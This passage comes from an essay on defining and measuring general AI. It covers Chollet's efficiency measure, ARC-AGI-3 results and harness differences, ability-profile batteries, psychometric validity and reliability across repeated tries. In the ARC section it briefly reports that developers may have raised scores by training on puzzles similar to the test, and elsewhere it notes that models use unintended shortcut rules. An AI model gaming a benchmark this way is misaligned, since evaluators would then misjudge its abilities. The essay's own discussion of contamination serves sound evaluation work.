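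Strangely, the weights also make the four tasks count for almost nothing. A program that described a child and a household would be enormously long. Even if 1,000 bits were enough, the weight would be $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$, so failing completely at raising a child would barely lower an agent's score. The score also gives no way to check whether an agent that did well in all the simpler environments would manage this one too. Defenders could reply that it surely would, and they may be right.

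### Chollet's measure

Chollet thinks an absolute scale of this kind is a mistake, and that the only sensible standard for now is the range of things people do. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a chosen range of tasks. He separates the learner from what it produces, which he calls a skill program. In his view, only the learner can be intelligent, however well the skill program performs. For example, a training method that can learn many games is a learner, and the finished player of one game is a skill program.

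Slightly simplified, the formula is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E}\,\right].$$

The average is over the tasks $T$ in the chosen range. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill required and $\omega_T$ is how much we value reaching it. $C$ is a course of training that gets the learner to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability that training goes that way, so a learner that only sometimes succeeds gets a lower score. The fraction at the end contains the main idea:

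- $P$ is prior knowledge, the share of a good solution that the system already had before training.
- $E$ is experience, the amount of relevant information that training supplied and the system did not yet have. If one learner absorbs in ten lessons what takes another a hundred, the first is charged for ten lessons and the second for all hundred.
- $GD$ is the difficulty of generalisation, the share of a good solution that neither the starting knowledge nor the simplest answer to the training examples would provide. Suppose every practice landing takes place in still air. The simplest program that lands perfectly in practice has no rule for crosswinds, so a learner that can also land in a crosswind has gone beyond its training.

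A system therefore scores highly if it starts with little and gets far beyond what it was given. Someone still has to choose the range of tasks and the values $\omega_T$, as Chollet accepts. Like Yann LeCun, he considers human intelligence highly specialised, but he keeps the word "general" and treats it as a matter of degree. His measure has no pass mark. Like Legg and Hutter's, it relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. He offers it as a guide for designing tests.

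### Two pilots

Suppose two systems fly equally well, one after 50 hours of practice and the other after a million simulated hours. If the four-task test measures only what a system has done or can do now, both get the same mark for flying. If both can also earn a degree, run a business and raise a child, both count as general under the test, regardless of how much practice each needed.

Chollet's measure gives them very different scores. For a fair comparison, he takes two systems that reach the same skill from similar prior knowledge, and counts the one that needed less experience as more intelligent. The table uses invented numbers, sets the value and skill terms to 1, and adds an autopilot whose engineers programmed everything in advance.

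| System | $P$ | $E$ | $GD$ | $GD/(P+E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies after 50 hours | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Flies after a million hours | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Programmed autopilot | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second system practised 20,000 times as long, but I have given it only 16 times the experience, because most of those hours would have repeated things it already knew. I have also given it a generous value for generalisation difficulty ($GD$), since a million hours would cover nearly every situation a pilot meets and leave little to work out. If $GD$ fell to 0.05, the second system's score would be 0.01. The autopilot needed no practice, but it scores zero because its engineers supplied the whole solution.

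Measured learning speed depends heavily on when measurement starts. A twenty-year-old who learns to fly in 50 hours has already spent two decades learning to see, steer and follow instructions, while a language model that learned in the same time might already have been trained on every flying manual in print. Chollet admits that measuring prior knowledge fully would be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar amounts. This severely restricts comparisons on the four tasks, because people and machines start with such different knowledge.

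Slow learning is also a bigger handicap in some of the tasks than in others. A million hours in a simulator is enough for half a million two-hour flights, but a million hours of childcare, day and night, covers only about six childhoods. A system that needs hundreds of thousands of attempts can get them in a flight simulator but not with children. A developer would therefore find it much harder to make up for slow learning with practice in raising a child than in flying, but could still try to do so with other people's written experience.

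### A test made of unfamiliar games

Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, which runs a series of tests based on his ideas. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different and the official ones are secret. Even so, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, believes that AI developers got some of their scores by training on similar puzzles, whether or not they meant to. A developer can have a model invent millions of these puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3, when given only grids of numbers, referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt hadn't mentioned them.

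The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. An AI model gets the grid as text and a prompt containing little more than an instruction to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge should help little. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

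The score depends on how many actions the player needs, and thinking is free. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, it gets

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline. Twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a player that matches the baseline on the first four and never finishes the fifth scores 10/15, or 67%. The final score is the average over all the games.

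Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. The human baseline for each level comes from the median performer among those who completed it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true of people collectively, but most individuals would not come close to a perfect score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

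### Why Astra has two scores

When the benchmark launched, the best AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In September, when leading figures at OpenAI and Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another, called the provider adapter. Neither harness contains hints about the games, but they differ in what the model can remember.

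A model like Astra generates private reasoning before each move. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes down and discards the rest of its reasoning. The adapter preserves that reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

OpenAI had already studied the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn, without the plans behind its earlier moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in finding that a low score was caused by the harness, but Astra's results, which ARC Prize measured itself, fit the explanation.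 With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected Astra's score. When told to reason only a little, it scored 98.0% with the adapter and 17.5% with the standard harness.

ARC Prize reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness tests all companies' models under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under them. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its makers designed for it. I think the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, since none of the human testers had to forget their train of thought after every move. With the adapter, Astra averaged about half as many actions per level as the human baseline.

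Newer models have scored higher. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) adds that it did so with the adapter and scored 70.3% with the standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. The gap was wider for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% with the standard harness.

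### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition a perfect score is a good sign but not proof, as ARC Prize had said from the start. The games are small and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and nothing changes until the player acts, whereas an aircraft keeps moving while the pilot thinks. Each level also has a definite goal, even if the player has to discover it, but running a business has no point at which it is won. The organisation plans a fourth version for early 2027, which Faisal says will require inventing new ideas.

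The score also captures only part of Chollet's formula. The number of actions measures $E$, the experience a player needed during the game, but not $P$, the knowledge it already had. A model trained on millions of similar games would need few actions and would score the same as a fast learner. The foundation tries to prevent this by keeping the official games secret and making them unlike the public ones. This makes such training harder, but outsiders can't inspect what Astra was trained on.

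The comparison changes again if efficiency is measured in money. Astra's run with the adapter cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game if it covered the 55 games in that set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as other things one might want a learner to limit, and a system can easily be ahead on one measure and behind on another.

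### Frozen skills

A stronger version of the learning view holds that today's AI barely has skills in the sense that people do. Yarrow Bouchard argued this in a November 2025 essay, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence".

Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It began by imitating human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard imagines a professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, which is about 23 years of practice. Even with this exaggerated amount of practice, the human learned more than 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar.

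Speed of learning matters because opponents adapt. Some top players suspected that AlphaStar stopped rising in the rankings because the few hundred people at its level met it repeatedly and learned its habits. AlphaStar's training had ended, so it could not learn from its defeats. Bouchard thinks a match of five games in one sitting favours the machine, while a hundred games spread over a month would favour the human. When we say that someone can play StarCraft, we assume they can respond to a strategy they've never seen.

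Bouchard concludes that making models bigger won't produce general intelligence, partly because the necessary data often doesn't exist. For example, privacy keeps nearly all psychotherapy sessions unrecorded, so a system that needs thousands of times more examples than a human trainee will never get them. This part of the argument is still persuasive. But the 2,500-fold figure doesn't account for prior knowledge. A new human player already knows what a battle, a map and an enemy are, while AlphaStar had to learn all that from game data. The essay also relied on the claim that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any academic field, which stopped being true in 2026. Its claim that scaling hardly improves generalisation is hard to reconcile with ARC-AGI-3 scores, which rose from under 1% to 99.9% in six months, although outsiders don't know how much of that rise came from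 scale.

The most direct reply to Bouchard is that a model with frozen weights can still learn within a conversation. The weights, which are the numbers set during training, stay fixed while people use the model, but everything it has seen and thought in the conversation also affects what it does next. OpenAI's experiment illustrates this, though it was not a response to Bouchard. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same weights in both harnesses, but it played more coherently and improved more during a game when it could remember its reasoning. Astra then learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people need. Bouchard considers such quick learning from very little data essential to general intelligence.

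This is learning on a small scale, though. The games take people a few minutes, and the model itself is unchanged when the conversation ends. A harness can save notes for next time, but a system that relies on notes has to find the right note and understand it again. Nobody has used these games to show that a model could build up experience over a month of matches against the same opponents, let alone over years in a business.

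The other reply is that efficiency matters little as long as the work gets done. Chollet himself grants that skill is the right thing to measure if all you want is the specified task. An airline passenger cares how well the pilot flies, not how many hours the pilot practised. Machines can also share what they learn, whereas every human pilot has to start from the beginning. If one system practises for a million hours and its makers then install it in 20,000 aircraft, that is 50 hours per aircraft, the same as the fast learner would need if each copy had to learn separately. With a larger fleet, the slow learner needs less practice per aircraft than the fast one.

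Training a system on many examples works well as long as the task stays the same, or changes slowly enough for the makers to retrain the system in time. Flying mostly meets that condition, and running a business meets it less well. Much of what a parent needs to know is about one particular child, who keeps changing, so a system that needs years of examples to understand a five-year-old will not be ready until the child is much older.

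## The view that generality is a profile of separate abilities

Pilots, students, business owners and parents all use memory, so an examiner could test a machine's memory directly instead of waiting to see whether it can run a business. Similar tests of other abilities, such as reasoning and vision, would produce a profile with a separate score for each. Testing would take hours rather than years, and a low score would show which ability was missing.

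Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, calls this ability-oriented evaluation and contrasts it with task-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does a particular job. Task-oriented evaluation suits specialised machines, whose owners only want the job done. But such a machine's results partly reflect its engineers' ability, as Chollet also argued, and Hernández-Orallo credits Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov to its research team, helped by a powerful computer. An examiner of a general system needs to know what it can do or learn to do, including on new problems.

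An ability test still consists of tasks, because we can observe memory only through what someone remembers. But the examiner draws a broader conclusion from the result. If a student recites a list of twelve words, someone testing that task concludes that she can recite the list, while someone testing her memory infers how well she would remember names or directions. The broader conclusion is more useful but also more likely to be wrong.

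### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

The most detailed battery of this kind is in *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published with 32 co-authors in October 2025. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency".

To decide what that includes, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The model has three layers, with the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction or finding a path through a maze, at the bottom. Psychologists derived the layers from test scores. If people who remember word lists well also tend to remember strings of digits well, but aren't especially good at rotating shapes in their heads, the two memory tests probably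 require a shared ability that the shape test doesn't. Almost all the major intelligence tests now follow the model, though some psychologists dispute it.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten broad abilities for machines and define AGI as a total score of 100. Each ability is worth up to ten points, so breadth counts for more than excellence in one area.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
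|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information briefly | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
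| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly, without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple things quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability is divided into narrower ones, which are scored separately. On-the-spot reasoning has four points for induction, two each for deduction and for working out what other people believe, and one each for planning and adaptation. In one planning question, the model must plan a 14-day trip to three European cities using only certain direct flights, and meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The adaptation test is a card-sorting task from clinical psychology in which the player isn't told the rule, only whether each choice was right. GPT-5 earned the planning point but not the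 adaptation one. To test memory storage, an examiner might mention a grocery list one day and ask for it the next. Neither model earned any points for memory storage.

Human graders award the points, and they don't use a fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task, give examples, and let graders use the best tests available at the time. Because developers may have trained on public questions, graders should also try rephrased or similar ones. This makes the battery hard to game, but two careful graders could give the same system different totals.

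The weighting is odd in places. Planning is worth one point, the same as pointer fluency, which a system can show by using a mouse to draw as many circles as possible in twenty seconds. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable, and someone hiring a manager would presumably choose very different ones.

The scores are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the website of *A Definition of AGI* lists no later model. Newer systems would very likely score higher. GPT-6 Astra, for example, worked out the unexplained rules of the games in ARC-AGI-3, a task much like the adaptation task that GPT-5 failed. But nobody can calculate a newer system's total score without running the whole battery of tests.

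### An average of 90 with no memory

Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that earns full marks for nine abilities and nothing for long-term memory storage. Its average is 90%, but they compare its condition to amnesia. It could pass an accountancy exam and then forget every night which customers had paid. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

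Hernández-Orallo lists worst-case scoring as an alternative to averaging. It keeps only the lowest result. If $s_i$ is the percentage score for ability $i$, the two methods give

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i = \frac{9 \times 100 + 0}{10} = 90, \qquad \min_i s_i = 0.$$

If a test requires at least 50% in every part, this system fails, while a system that scores 60% in every part passes, although its average is 30 points lower. The four-task test works the same way.

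The definition itself avoids this problem, because a total of 100 requires full marks for everything. The average misleads people when they take 90% to mean "nearly there". But requiring full marks excludes blind people, who would lose most of the points for visual processing, and deaf people, who would lose most of those for auditory processing. Few people with all their senses would reach 100 either. The four-task test also excluded blind people.

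Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise between the average and the minimum, using the family of generalised means:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more. The formula becomes the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores, as $p$ approaches 0, and only the lowest score matters as $p$ approaches $-\infty$. Fourati averages the results for all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 24%.

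These measures change sharply when a score is near zero. In the example above, the geometric mean is 0% if memory scores 0%, 63% if it scores 1%, and 89% if it scores 30%. The first percentage point raises the mean more than the other 99 together, yet no grader could reliably tell 0% from 1%. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends entirely on that choice, since a true zero would make it 0%. The plain list of ten scores is more informative than any of these totals.

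### Breadth and performance on separate scales

A total also mixes up how many kinds of task a system can do with how well it does them. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind separate the two in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), which defines five levels of performance. An Emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. Competent, Expert and Virtuoso systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone, according to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Each level has a narrow and a general version. For example, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a Virtuoso Narrow AI, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was an Emerging AGI.

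The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question. A machine must match the median pilot to count as competent at flying. To be a Competent AGI, a system has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical skills make a system more general, but Morris and colleagues don't require them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI. Morris and colleagues disagree because, in their view, a system that can attempt almost anything but isn't reliably correct doesn't perform well enough.

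They don't require deployment either, only a demonstration, which brings them close to the readiness reading of the four-task test. That suits flying, because a simulator can provide much of the demonstration. It doesn't suit raising a child, because nobody can simulate a whole childhood convincingly, so a full demonstration would require deploying the system to raise a real child.

The scheme describes performance in much more detail than breadth. It classes a system as either narrow or general, and the word "most" doesn't specify which tasks count. So a Competent AGI could fail at flying, studying, business and parenting as long as it could do most other things. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* sets out graded levels of generality for AI agents, which is one way to describe breadth in more detail.

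### Ten faculties and a sample of people

DeepMind researchers followed up in March 2026 with a fuller account of what breadth should include. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) lists ten faculties, eight of them basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

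Unlike the earlier list, this one has separate headings for attention, metacognition and social cognition, but not for mathematics or general knowledge. It leaves out speed, which depends partly on hardware, but Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to measure that too.

Their testing procedure has three stages. First, evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. Next, a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, evaluators estimate what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty, and how uncertain each percentage is.

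Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for three invented systems. They found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a hackathon with Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, so that outside researchers could help build tests.

One of the invented systems beats the median person on all ten faculties, which most people couldn't do. If the faculties were independent, only $0.5^{10}$ of people, or one in 1,024, would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is larger, though it can't exceed half. Burnell and colleagues also write that a system that lags behind humans on even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. If lagging means scoring below the median, at least half of humans can't match it either.

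They recommend testing the whole system, including its harness and tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. The same model can then have different profiles in different harnesses. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system looks up the date of a battle online, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They think that when a model keeps rereading a long record of its past work, its working memory masks its lack of long-term memory, and that this becomes impractical when a task takes weeks. They may be right, but a long trial with a well-designed harness would be a better way to find out than a memory test.

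### Whether human tests work on machines

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI's score on a human intelligence test may not measure intelligence, because researchers have established what the score means only for people. They compare the test to a heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would take a reading of zero to mean that the robot was dead.

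In the usual statistical model, the score on question $i$ is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\xi$ is the ability, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the question depends on it, $\alpha_i$ is how easy the question is regardless of ability, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else, including luck. A comparison between two groups is fair only if equally able members of each can expect the same score on the question. Psychologists call this measurement invariance and check for it when they compare, say, native and non-native speakers of English. Sühr and colleagues want the same check before anyone compares people with machines.

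A working-memory question in *A Definition of AGI* may test a different ability in a language model than in a person. The examiner gives a short list of words, most of them nonsense, and asks for the nonsense words in alphabetical order. A person who has only heard the list must remember it, but a language model still has the list in its input while it answers, so for the model this may be a sorting task that needs hardly any memory. In 2023, GPT-4 got full marks for textual working memory and no marks for on-the-spot reasoning.

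Much of the evidence for the objection comes from tests of personality and attitudes. On one common personality questionnaire, people's average scores lie near the middle of a five-point scale. Some questions are scored in reverse, so a model that gives the same answer to everything can also score near the middle and look human. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) reports that changes people would barely notice, such as reversing the order of the questions, can substantially alter a model's answers. Sühr and colleagues also cite research in which models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality didn't match their behaviour in related tasks. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that consistent answers are necessary for such a test to be valid, but not sufficient.

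Ability tests have a sounder basis because their questions have right answers. A model that solves algebra problems has that ability, whatever happens inside it, and Burnell and colleagues deliberately judge what a system accomplishes rather than how. The difficulty returns when someone uses the algebra score to predict something else. People's test scores help to predict their results at school and work, but there is no comparable record for machines, which may reach the same answers differently. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites evidence that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 can match human accuracy while often using shortcut rules that the test's designers didn't intend.

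The better reply is to build tests for machines and check what the scores predict. Psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, has methods for this, and using them is different from giving a chatbot an old questionnaire. Sühr and colleagues want much the same thing, so the two sides are closer than their paper's title suggests. One of Sühr's co-authors, Olawale Salaudeen, is also an author of *A Definition of AGI*.

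### Right once or right every time

A single score for an ability also hides how often the ability fails. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google gave 18 models questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They used 136 such questions and three close variants of each, 544 in all, and asked each one six times.

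From the answers they estimated the usual measure, a model's chance of answering a question correctly on a single try. They also estimated its chance of answering a question and its three variants correctly four times each, which is sixteen tries without a mistake.

| Model | One try | All sixteen tries | All sixteen if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
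| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models are less than seven points apart with one try and nearly thirty points apart with sixteen. Refusals explain a little of this, since Opus 5.5 would reach 67.4% if its failures to answer counted as correct.

The last column raises the single-try score to the sixteenth power, so for Astra it is $0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$. Both models did much better than their figures in that column because their mistakes tended to fall on the same questions. Astra got nearly every question right every time and a few wrong every time. Consistent mistakes are also easier to find in testing than a fault that appears once in fifty attempts.

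The exam doesn't show that people are more dependable than these models. Human raters answered 90.8% of the 136 original questions correctly, with one try each and no calculators or other aids. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask anyone the same question repeatedly or test people on the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with Astra's 92.4%. If human slips were independent, the chance of answering a question correctly sixteen times in a row would be $0.908^{16}$, or about 21%, though people probably repeat their mistakes too. The researchers also chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the models would presumably do better on a random sample of easy questions.

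Most of the failures don't look like missing abilities. Each of the twelve best models made mistakes in some groups of four related questions. In 61% to 85% of those groups, depending on the model, all the mistakes were on one question, and the model answered the other three correctly all six times. A profile that records visual counting as either present or absent would describe these models badly. More thinking doesn't always help, either. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its all-sixteen score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones.

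The exam results also give some support to Sühr and colleagues. People did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones, while models did the opposite. That could mean only that models have different strengths, which a profile is meant to show. The results within the visual questions are more troubling. Models scored 81% on those that all four human raters solved and 88% on those that one rater missed. Four raters give only a rough idea of difficulty, but how hard a question is for people appears to be a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, even when both seem to be using the same ability.

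### What a profile would say about the four tasks

Of the four tasks, a profile is most informative about earning a degree. *A Definition of AGI* gives 40 of its 100 points to general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, and GPT-5 already had 36 of them. But GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which suggests it could struggle with a three- or four-year course in which later material builds on earlier.

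For flying, the same battery tests vision and reaction time but leaves out motor skills, which Burnell and colleagues include under generation. A pilot also has to use these abilities together. A system might score well on attention and motor control when evaluators test them separately, yet still drift off course whenever it has to answer the radio. Burnell and colleagues' composite faculties are meant to detect some such failures, but they cover problem solving and social situations, not piloting.

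Running a business depends heavily on memory storage, so GPT-5's lack of it would show up in a profile as a serious weakness. The profile would help much less in judging whether a system could find a product people want. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude specialised economic know-how and don't offer their score as a prediction of which jobs AI will automate.

Raising a child draws on social cognition and metacognition, but it also depends on what a system tends to do. Burnell and colleagues call these tendencies propensities, give willingness to take risks as an example, and leave them for separate study. A parent may be able to tell when a child is frightened but not bother to look. An ability test wouldn't reveal this, because people who know they are being tested usually look.

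Even where a profile covers the right abilities, its power to predict success at a whole undertaking is mostly unproven. To test it, researchers would have to measure the abilities of many systems, let them attempt the undertaking, and see whether those that scored poorly on planning, for example, were the ones that failed. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that this work remains to be done, and they consider trials of the actual job essential before anyone relies on a system to do it. Profiles therefore can't fully replace the long undertakings, because researchers need the undertakings to check the profiles. Simulated flights and university exams could provide such a check fairly soon, but one based on raising a child would take much longer.

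## Whether today's systems rely on purpose-built solutions

Like a list of completed tasks, a profile of abilities records what a system can do but not who made it able to do it. That omission matters to the complaint about purpose-built solutions, which is that for each of the very different things today's AI can do, people did work specific to that thing, and the system would have failed without that work.

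An AI system relies on a purpose-built solution when it needs engineering done specifically for a task. All AI takes engineering, and training a language model on a large part of the internet takes a great deal of it, but that work isn't purpose-built because it is no more for bookkeeping than for Greek history. Writing a bookkeeping program is purpose-built work. But if a model can already keep accounts and a firm buys a bookkeeping add-on because it is cheaper to run, the add-on is not evidence that the model relies on purpose-built solutions. Whether today's systems rely on them is therefore an empirical question, and the answer can vary by system and by task.

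### Four ways to cover a list

The simplest way for a laboratory to pass the four-task test is to write separate programs for flying an aircraft, earning a degree, running a business and raising a child. The engineers do all the adapting, and hardly anything they learn about landing an aircraft helps them write the childcare program.

The laboratory could instead use one model and train it for each task. The engineers would build a flight simulator that scores landings, collect old examinations with their answers, and simulate a market. The model would learn, and what it learns from one task may help with another, but people would still have chosen what it practises and built the settings for that practice. The result would meet the single-system condition if the engineers ended up with one set of weights, but not if they ended up with a separately tuned copy for each task, since those would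 be four systems derived from the same model.

Engineers can also leave the model unchanged and write a harness for each task. For the business, the harness might contain a ledger, an instruction to check the bank balance every morning, and a rule about when to reorder stock. The engineers have then put part of the skill in the software around the model.

Finally, the laboratory might have a system that builds or calls specialist programs by itself. When someone gives it a shop to run, it writes its own ledger and finds a forecasting program to use. The result could be identical to the harness that the engineers would have written, so inspecting the finished product would not show whether the system or the engineers wrote it.

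| Arrangement | Who adapts it to a new task | What a fifth task requires from people |
|---|---|---|
| Separate specialist programs | Engineers | A new program |
| One model with training for each task | Engineers design the practice, the model learns from it | A new round of training |
| One model with a harness for each task | Mostly engineers | A new harness |
| One system that builds or calls specialists | The system | Instructions and a budget |

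The last column suggests a way to measure the complaint. If $F$ is the work people put into a system before it meets any particular task, and $c$ is the extra work they do for each task, then $n$ tasks cost

$$H(n) = F + cn.$$

The complaint is that $c$ is large. To take invented numbers, suppose specialists need no shared groundwork but take ten person-years per task, while a general system needs 1,000 person-years of groundwork and then about 0.01 person-years, or a few days, per task. For four tasks, the specialists take 40 person-years and the general system just over 1,000. The totals are about equal at 100 tasks, and for 10,000 tasks the specialists take 100,000 person-years against the general system's 1,100. This illustrates a problem with the four-task test, which is so short that a sensible engineer who only wanted to pass it would build specialists.

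Real systems usually mix these arrangements, so there is little point in asking which one describes "today's AI". It is more useful to ask who added each part of a particular system and whether they added it for this task.

### From Watson to Gato

The best-known early version of the complaint is the 2012 remark by Adams and colleagues that moving IBM's Watson to a new field would be like brain surgery. They objected that Watson would need "not merely education" but new programming, along with people to score the relevant data. They did not object to teaching, and a human quiz champion who took a job in a hospital would also need months of it.

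In an earlier list of requirements, the AI researchers John Laird and Robert Wray called for a system whose structure stays fixed for all tasks. Adams and colleagues relaxed this to rule out only changes by the programmer, so a system may build specialized components for itself.

The line between education and surgery was easier to see in 2012 than it is now. With Watson, education meant giving it documents and surgery meant rewriting its code. When engineers train a neural network on a million insurance claims, they write little new code, and the claims change the network much as reading changes a student. But no student needs a million claims, and somebody had to collect them, label them and decide when to stop. Whether this training counts as education or surgery depends mostly on how much of that preparation the task required.

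DeepMind's Gato, presented by Scott Reed and colleagues in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), is an unusually clear example of this problem. It was a single network of about 1.2 billion parameters that could play Atari games, caption images, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm. The researchers turned words, image patches, button presses and joint movements into sequences of numbered tokens, and trained the network to predict the next token. When the next token was a button press, the prediction became the move. Gato was trained on 604 tasks, and on more than 450 of them it scored at least halfway from random play to an expert's score.

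Gato was a single network, not a bundle of programs, so it clearly met the single-system condition. But most of its tasks involved games and simulated robots, and the training data for these came largely from specialist agents that had each learned one task by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). Gato learned to imitate them. Nearly all of these tasks had therefore already been solved, and Gato's generality consisted of fitting the solutions into one network.

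Gato's performance on new tasks is more informative. Reed and colleagues wanted to prompt it with a demonstration of each new task, but a demonstration had too many tokens to fit in its short memory, so they retrained it on examples of each task instead. Its earlier training helped with some of the held-out tasks but not with the Atari game Boxing, perhaps because the game looked so unlike anything in its training data.

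Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's creators, declared "The Game is Over!" and said the remaining work was a matter of scale. Gary Marcus replied that Gato was an example of what he called "alt intelligence", which substitutes enormous amounts of data for intelligence. Others pointed out that Gato did few of its many tasks well, and its creators admitted that its chat was often superficial or wrong. This last criticism was fair but the least important, since a larger network would probably have done better. Gato's dependence on 604 prepared tasks came from its method, and a larger network would not have removed it.

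### Solved, but how?

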